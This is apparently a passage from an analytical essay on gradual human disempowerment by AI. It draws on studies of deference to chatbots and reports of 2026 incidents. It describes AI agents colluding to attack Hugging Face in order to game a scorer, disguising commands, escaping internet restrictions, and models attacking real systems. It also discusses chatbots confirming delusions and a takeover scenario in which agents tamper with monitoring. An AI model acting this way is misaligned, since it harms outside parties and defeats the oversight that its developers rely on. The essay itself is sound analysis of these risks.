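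Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators that people are losing political influence, including how large a role AI plays in courts, policy and security, how well democratic procedures still change outcomes, and how complex legislation is, as a rough measure of whether people can understand it. Complexity is a poor indicator on its own, because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and AI might make them simpler.

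An agency could measure the gap between formal and real authority more directly with an experiment. One group of officials would decide a set of benefit claims without seeing the AI's recommendations, and a similar group would decide the same claims after seeing them. If the first group's decisions matched the recommendations 80 per cent of the time and the second group's 98 per cent, the system would have changed the outcome of about 18 claims in every hundred and removed nine-tenths of the disagreements, even though officials signed every decision.

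That result would not show who was right. The agency could learn more by planting recommendations with known errors and counting how many the officials caught. A low override rate is harmless if officials catch nearly all of these errors, but a bad sign if they miss most of them. None of the three governments is known to have published such a test, so outsiders cannot tell how much real authority has moved from officials to AI.

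### Laws, courts and reversals

European law has started to consider how much a decision relies on automation, even when a human formally makes it. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores but left loan decisions to the bank. The court held that producing the score can itself count as the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a government that has people approve AI recommendations without examining them.

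The EU's AI Act adds a duty to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that help decide who is entitled to public benefits. Using AI to draft a law or analyse procurement data does not automatically count as high-risk, so DW overstates the act when it says it requires human approval of every algorithm that influences public administration.

Requirements for human oversight are weaker than they look. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that promising it makes faulty systems easier to adopt. He proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the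 planned oversight works. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory oversight as a stopgap, because the more expense or delay it adds, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

Legislatures and courts have nonetheless resisted some of these uses. In September 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to block funding for the Medicare trial, but the trial began on schedule four months later. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, ruling that it violated the right to private life.

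The clearest example of a reversal is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a system much simpler than modern AI. From 2016 it averaged welfare recipients' annual income across the year and compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks. Anyone with irregular earnings could appear to have been overpaid. The government then demanded repayment and left recipients to prove the demands wrong. In November 2019 it conceded in court that this method was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. A judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

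Robodebt suggests that people can take authority back after a government has automated it, but that doing so can take a long time. Members of an administrative tribunal had been finding such debts unlawful since 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. Robodebt's victims also knew they had been affected because each received a bill, whereas someone living under a slightly worse aviation rule would receive no notice and have no particular reason to ask who wrote the first draft.

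## People who defer to chatbots

Officials who approve an AI's draft without reading it are often short of time or under orders, but someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative, then sends the break-up message it writes, is not. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over much of culture voluntarily, because AI can supply patience, affection and advice that other people often can't. To see whether this is happening, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

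### What the researchers measured

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, contrary to her own values. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but submit a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates her view.

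The study has one measure for each of these problems.

| Measure | A severe case | Severe | Moderate | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | None found |
| Delegated actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 5,600 |

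A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" from one rater and a "severe" from the other count as agreement. When severe cases are this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would outnumber the real ones. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

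The severe and moderate columns show only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. The researchers compare this with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could disempower the patient, but a good doctor uses this position in the patient's interest. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for users who acted on false beliefs or expressed regret, for instance by saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. They think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

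### Who deferred, and about what

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm on some measure, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, the largest category.

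In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. In others, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, and Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this help. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgment "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting".

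The measure of delegated actions covers only decisions that involve a person's values, so it wouldn't count a programmer who accepts code without reading it. The low rate for software therefore doesn't show that programmers keep control of their work. Anthropic (2026) later let a Stanford University laboratory study delegation more broadly, using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The laboratory found that in over half of them, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. People seem to hand over important work much more often than they hand over the decision about what it is for.

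### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't explain the whole increase.

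The researchers don't say what caused the rise. Its timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. As the models improved, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about basic errors, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. The rate in rated conversations could therefore rise even if Claude's users as a whole deferred no more than before.

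Users gave the affected conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. AI companies use these kinds of ratings to train their models. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over. Choosing the answers with the highest scores barely changed how often Claude did so, which suggests that this kind of training may not make the problem much worse but doesn't correct it.

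### How AI could take over culture

Sharma and colleagues argue that competition at work connects these private conversations to gradual disempowerment. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people using AI will compete with people working without it. If the AI users win because they are faster, but their work expresses the AI's values more than their own, important work will reflect less of what people want. The study doesn't test whether this would happen. The researchers also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without much individual deference of this kind.

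Kulveit and colleagues describe a more direct route through culture. They treat ideas, stories and customs as variants that compete to spread. Harmful variants usually died out if they ruined the communities that held them, but AI could keep spreading them by creating, choosing and passing on ideas itself. Ideas that AI systems can easily produce and repeat would then have an advantage, and they could change faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

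An early example of a pattern spreading from one AI to another through human writing is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did much of the spreading, and AI companies noticed the pattern and now usually train their models to avoid it.

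The old protection was also weaker than the argument suggests, because a culture's dependence on human hosts protects a community's survival much better than it protects the welfare of everyone in it. Chinese families, for example, bound their daughters' feet for centuries, although this crippled them.

Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture* (2026) that cultural disempowerment is hard for the people affected to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but culture shapes what they want, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. This is possible, and Lerner thought something similar had helped to secure women's cooperation with patriarchy. But it makes the theory hard to test, because people's satisfaction doesn't show whether they have been captured. A fair test has to measure whether AI changes people's views without relying on whether they mind.

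### Persuasion in everyday use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 American voters. After participants had used a new chatbot for four weeks, some got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

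The hidden persuasion mostly failed for lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent of that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The comparison is biased towards open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 over three weeks.

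This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could secretly steer its users' politics. It is less reassuring about the people in the Claude study, who raised the subject themselves and asked for a verdict, so their conversations lacked the obstacle that made the hidden persuasion fail.

AI could also change whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to use none. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). People who used the flattering AI still slightly preferred to ask friends and family.

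### Trust without feedback

People can learn when to trust an AI, but only if they find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser with a perfect record 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without the answers, the figures were 38 per cent for the adviser that had always been right and 48 per cent for the one that had always been wrong, and the difference was not significant.

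Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films and gave them access to an AI that nearly always answered wrongly. In one of their five experiments, access to the AI cut "I don't know" answers from 17 to 1 per cent and correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Small rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the AI less, but barely increased their willingness to say that they didn't know. The experiment shows how people respond to bad advice, not how often they get it. Stronger models correctly answered most of the questions the researchers tried on them.

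### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, this group solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded more weak performers from the group without AI, which probably exaggerated the gap. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this, and the scores were closer, at 71 and 77 per cent (a gap of 0.20 standard deviations).

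People who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. They had chosen how to use it, so the difference might partly reflect motivation. In a longer trial with about 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17 per cent, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

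The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. Polish researchers studied 19 doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors among them found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths and neither assigned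 doctors at random.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict something much worse, a tipping point beyond which people lose their skills almost permanently. They model the change in human skill as

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is skill on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the share of work people delegate, α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is set at 0.01. People learn only from the work they still do, and they forget as they delegate. In the simulations, skill collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance, but people keep most of their skill if they do a fifth of tasks without AI.

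The permanence comes from the formula's assumption that, with no delegation, a complete beginner learns about 25 times more slowly than someone with half of full skill. Real beginners often improve quickly. Park and colleagues also set one of their forgetting rates from the Polish study, whose result did not recur among the Norwegian doctors. The model justifies testing people's skills regularly, but not believing in that particular threshold.

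### When deference is sensible

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants. They also accept that children reasonably defer to their parents, and that some adults reasonably defer to other people.

It makes sense for people to defer to an adviser on a question of fact if they can stop relying on the adviser and someone, not necessarily them, checks the answers. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little verification or thought. Patients defer to surgeons in much the same way. Licensing boards, hospital records and lawsuits provide some of the checking that patients can't do, but there is no equivalent for chatbots that advise on marriages.

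Personal questions are harder because they may have no correct answer to check the advice against. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice, for example, will never learn how staying would have turned out. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that most research on reliance concerns tasks with verifiable answers.

Sharma and colleagues believe that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values risks disempowering them even if it means well. A critic could answer that everyone gets values partly from other people. If a chatbot persuades a man that he has treated his brother badly, he may have learned something true. Regret is a poor test of whether he was disempowered, because people can regret good decisions and be happy with delusions. A better test is whether he would still accept the chatbot's judgment after hearing the best case against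 it, and whether he could have rejected it.

Even if each person's deference passes that test, the combined effect may be harmful. Friends and relatives give conflicting advice, so their biases partly cancel out, but a few chatbots advising most of a country could push everyone in the same direction. The company that trained a chatbot could gain influence over an election even if every voter remained free to ignore the chatbot's advice. A one-point shift can decide a close election, but the estimate by Velez and colleagues is too imprecise to show that hidden persuasion would shift the vote by even that much.

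## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the reaction to them

People who defer to chatbots give up control in steps too small for anyone to report. In 2026, AI systems made headlines by breaking into real organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their hacking abilities. Gradual disempowerment could happen without break-ins or any other identifiable event, but these incidents help to test the scenario because they show how quickly people notice that an AI system has escaped their control, what they do about it and what they leave unchanged.

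### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on a computer by themselves. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and bring back a hidden code, without help from the others. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into its servers and downloaded private data before the company shut them out on 13 July.

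Two outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they assumed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

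The investigators used AI to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

The agents cooperated on a scale that nobody had planned. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would make them fail their own task but give the other agents information about the scorer. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and a few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for data. None of them tried to alert a person, and the investigators found at most six that had considered it.

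About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found few attempts to deceive people, but they relied on AI to read most of the material and could have missed some. OpenAI had limited the investigation to certain dates and questions. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the American board that examines air crashes, by law if necessary.

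### The incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the connection was live.

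In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. An unreleased research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack.

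Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and had been reckless about the harm. Each model had worked alone, and the researchers found no attempt to hide anything or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

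This was a company's assessment of its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. The faulty connection does not explain everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

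At both companies, the models did serious harm while pursuing a test result. The investigators found no plan to take power, and the agents at Hugging Face lost their access within about two days of breaking in. These incidents show that AI systems can escape human control for a time, which matters most for the risk of an AI takeover. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would lose influence by handing over work to AI.

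### Pauses, lawsuits and regulators

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented this as part of a general tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the break-in. It also introduced automated monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert must stop the training run or test unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

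A month later, an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company then stopped training, testing and some uses of its most capable models. This second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and the first is also over. On 23 October, OpenAI said that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

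Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The case is at an early stage. Florida had sued the company in June, and eight other states did so on 14 October, but according to Tech Policy Press those suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, such as encouragement of delusions and suicide. They are part of the wider resistance to AI companies rather than a response to the break-ins.

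By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the European market and to fine its provider, but some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing.

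None of this stopped companies from developing more capable AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three weeks later, it acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it found in Mythos 5.

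### Small harms and a final shock

A series of incidents like these might matter more than any one of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

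| Account | How people lose control | Decisive event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems seize power | The seizure | AI rules |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Harms from AI weaken institutions until a shock brings them down | The shock | Civilisation collapses |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in one role after another | None | Institutions run with little human influence |

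Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off a financial crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The society has already lost its capacity to recover from blackouts that a healthier one might have got through.

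Kasirzadeh's trigger is an event, but it may not be an initiating event in the strict sense. She holds that a modest shock is enough once institutions are weak. If the attack on the power grids had failed, a banking crisis a year later might have had the same effect, in which case the collapse did not depend on the attack. Historians have a similar debate about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, and some think Europe would soon have gone to war without it. Kasirzadeh's trigger also destroys a social order without putting a new system of domination in its place.

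She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because most societies recovered from it, partly thanks to vaccines that depended on international research and trade.

The break-ins resemble the early harms in Kasirzadeh's story, but they would support her hypothesis only if they also left society less able to deal with the next one. So far the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face expelled the agents and OpenAI strengthened its defences, but another OpenAI agent got past the company's restrictions in September. A few months is too short to show a trend. Kasirzadeh also allows for local recoveries along a worsening path, so even several years of successful repairs would not refute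 her hypothesis. She acknowledges that researchers still need to find early warning signs that a society is losing its ability to contain such harms.

### Jedlička's missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. He says they leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that limits it. In his view, they treat people as onlookers as society slides towards disaster, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

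His historical examples are the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data as precursors of something similar. He expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it against those who have lost work or autonomy. Professionals who lose their jobs may also organise better than nineteenth-century labourers could. He doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

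Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. Forecasting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

He overstates the charge about feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions negative feedback that might at some point fail to contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how the economy, culture and the state restrain one another, and give reasons to expect those restraints to weaken together. But he is right that neither paper says much about who would organise against AI, what they would demand or when they might win.

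His precedents also show that resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the textile industry continued to mechanise. The Swing rioters did better, although the authorities punished them harshly too. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. If the state's ability to suppress protest partly decides the outcome, automated policing would make resistance harder, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

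### What the resistance left alone

The events of 2026 support Jedlička on one point, that a scenario in which nobody reacts to dangerous AI would have been wrong within weeks. OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a planned release, a state went to court, and European regulators began asking questions. But companies and public officials took nearly all of these steps, and there was less of the popular resistance he has in mind.

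A defender of the gradual disempowerment scenario can reply that the reaction was to something visible. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and the agents had plainly done something nobody had authorised. The remedies therefore mostly concerned containment, such as cutting internet connections and stopping suspicious training runs. None of them limits how much ordinary work a firm or ministry may give to an AI system that behaves as intended. The US transport department could still use AI to draft regulations, and a user could still ask a chatbot whether to leave her husband. Handing over decisions a little at a time gives opponents no target comparable to the machines that the Luddites broke.

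Responding to the break-ins required delegating even more work to AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defences, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Delegating this work was probably better than leaving it undone, because no human team could have read so much, but it means that people now rely on AI to check whether AI is under control. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written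 reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

People kept some important decisions for themselves. Under OpenAI's new rule, for instance, a person's failure to explain an alert is a reason to stop, which gives staff more authority over training than before. A visible disaster can also lead to reforms of slower harms. After a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 people in 1911, New York passed more than thirty labour laws, including some unrelated to fire, such as limits on working hours. The break-ins could lead to similar reforms if courts or legislators begin to ask what else AI should not do without a person's approval. By early December 2026 the measures against OpenAI and Anthropic had not gone that far, so the defender's reply still holds for now.

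### Recognising a founding event

Even people who are looking for the moment when they lose control may be unable to recognise it. The philosopher Arthur Danto explained one reason in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on what happened later. Whether an event founded something also depends on what happened later. The Americans who signed the Declaration of Independence in 1776 meant to found a state but could not know that they would succeed, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody even intends the outcome.

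Upheavals can surprise the people who take part in them. Jedlička cites the economist Timur Kuran, who argued in 1989 that revolutions are hard to foresee because people hide their discontent until they see others express theirs. Jedlička therefore accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before resistance suddenly breaks out.

In 2026 the companies took time even to recognise the danger, which is easier than predicting where it will lead. On 4 July, three days before OpenAI began the tests that led to the attack, heavy use by earlier agents caused an outage on their shared system. OpenAI investigated, repaired a security weakness and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. It then approved new tests, and by the following evening agents were again leaving one another messages. OpenAI had fixed the weakness but had not stopped the agents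 from looking for another. Anthropic did not notice its fourth incident, which took place in January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worries that the next serious incident could be harder to see. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. This figure is an impression, not a measurement. She suggests that future agents might secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, tamper with its monitoring and draw in newer models. Meanwhile, the company would hand them more of its work, and governments and armies would come to depend on the same systems. The agents could then seize power openly. She thought such agents could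 be capable of establishing a foothold within about six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover by then.

Cotra's scenario combines sudden and gradual loss of control. If the takeover depended on the first secret foothold, that foothold would be an initiating event, although people would see only routine delegation. So when nobody has identified an initiating event, it may not have happened, or people may have missed it. The break-ins make it more believable that people could miss an important event, since the companies overlooked or misread several smaller ones. They do not show that control can pass without such an event.

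In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat disempowerment as permanent only if people lose the ability to take back what they have delegated. They think permanent disempowerment could result from accumulated dependence, without a single decisive incident. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may still be able to replace the AI or change the rules. But this ability could also disappear gradually, with no clear date. A ministry might be able to manage without AI one year but not five years later, after its experienced staff had retired one by one, and nobody there would have had reason to see any one retirement as a turning point.

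## What the cases share and where they differ

In both cases, many small acts add up to a result that nobody intended. A ministry loses its experienced staff one retirement at a time, and lenders in a Babylonian town took one debtor's family at a time. The table shows how far the resemblance goes.

| Feature | Patriarchy in the ancient Near East | Gradual disempowerment | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
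| Locally sensible steps | Families arranged useful marriages, and lenders recovered their silver | Firms cut costs, officials save time, users get advice | Close, but most social change has this feature |
| Cooperation by those who lose | Wives sought protectors and taught their daughters to obey | People hand over work and decisions, under pressure or by choice | Partial |
| Honours that outlast power | Goddesses and priestesses kept their standing | Elections continue with less effect | Unproven |
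| Institutions that reinforce each other | Household, law and kingship | Economy, culture and state | Fairly close |
| Late recognition | After some 3,500 years | Warnings came before most of the change | Poor |
| Value of the losers' work | High throughout | Falls towards nothing | Opposite |
| Who gains | Men, some much more than others | Owners of AI, possibly AI systems | Different |
| Force | Conquest, slavery and legal punishment | None necessary at the start | Different |
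| Pace | About 100 generations | Possibly a few decades | Very different |
| Reversal | Women's work, campaigns and eventually votes | Votes, regulation and the redesign of AI | Unknown |

### How close the similarities are

Locally sensible steps are weak evidence of a common process, because nearly every large social change consists of them. Serfdom in England, for example, ended through such steps. After the Black Death of 1348 and 1349, landlords short of tenants competed for them by easing their terms, one manor and one lease at a time. By about 1600 serfdom had practically disappeared, although Parliament never abolished it. This change was as piecemeal and unplanned as those Lerner describes, but it made a large group of people freer. Lerner herself told historians looking for patterns to expect that similar results may come from different causes and through very different processes.

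Women's cooperation with patriarchy resembles firms' adoption of AI more than individuals' use of chatbots. Wives went along because giving up a man's protection risked poverty or worse, and firms automate because refusing risks bankruptcy. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage can stop without any comparable risk.

The comparison between goddesses and elections has problems on both sides. Elections that continue without affecting what an AI-run government does are still a forecast, and Mesopotamian women may never have had any power to lose while people went on honouring goddesses.

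The two accounts match most closely on mutual reinforcement, because both specify what each institution gives the others. Lerner wrote that the family "not merely mirrors the order in the state" but creates and constantly reinforces it. Kings and household heads upheld each other's authority, and companies in the AI scenario turn profit into political influence and influence into more profit. But such links can preserve a good arrangement as easily as a bad one. If economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, their influence on one another should help keep it that way until something else disturbs it. In the scenario, the disturbance is the falling need for human work, so the argument still depends mainly on that.

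Late recognition hardly fits the AI scenario. Lerner asked why women took more than 3,500 years to become conscious of their subordination, whereas Christiano, Critch and Russell, and Kulveit and colleagues all published their warnings while people still did most of the world's work. Lerner explained the delay by comparing women with enslaved people, who could limit their masters' power partly because they kept alive a collective memory of having been free. Most women knew of no earlier independence to remember. People who lost their influence to AI would be more like the enslaved people in this respect, because they would have centuries of newspapers, court records and election results showing the influence they once had.

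### Needed but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Patriarchy, as Lerner describes it, may be the largest counterexample. No society could survive without women, yet men held power over them for thousands of years.

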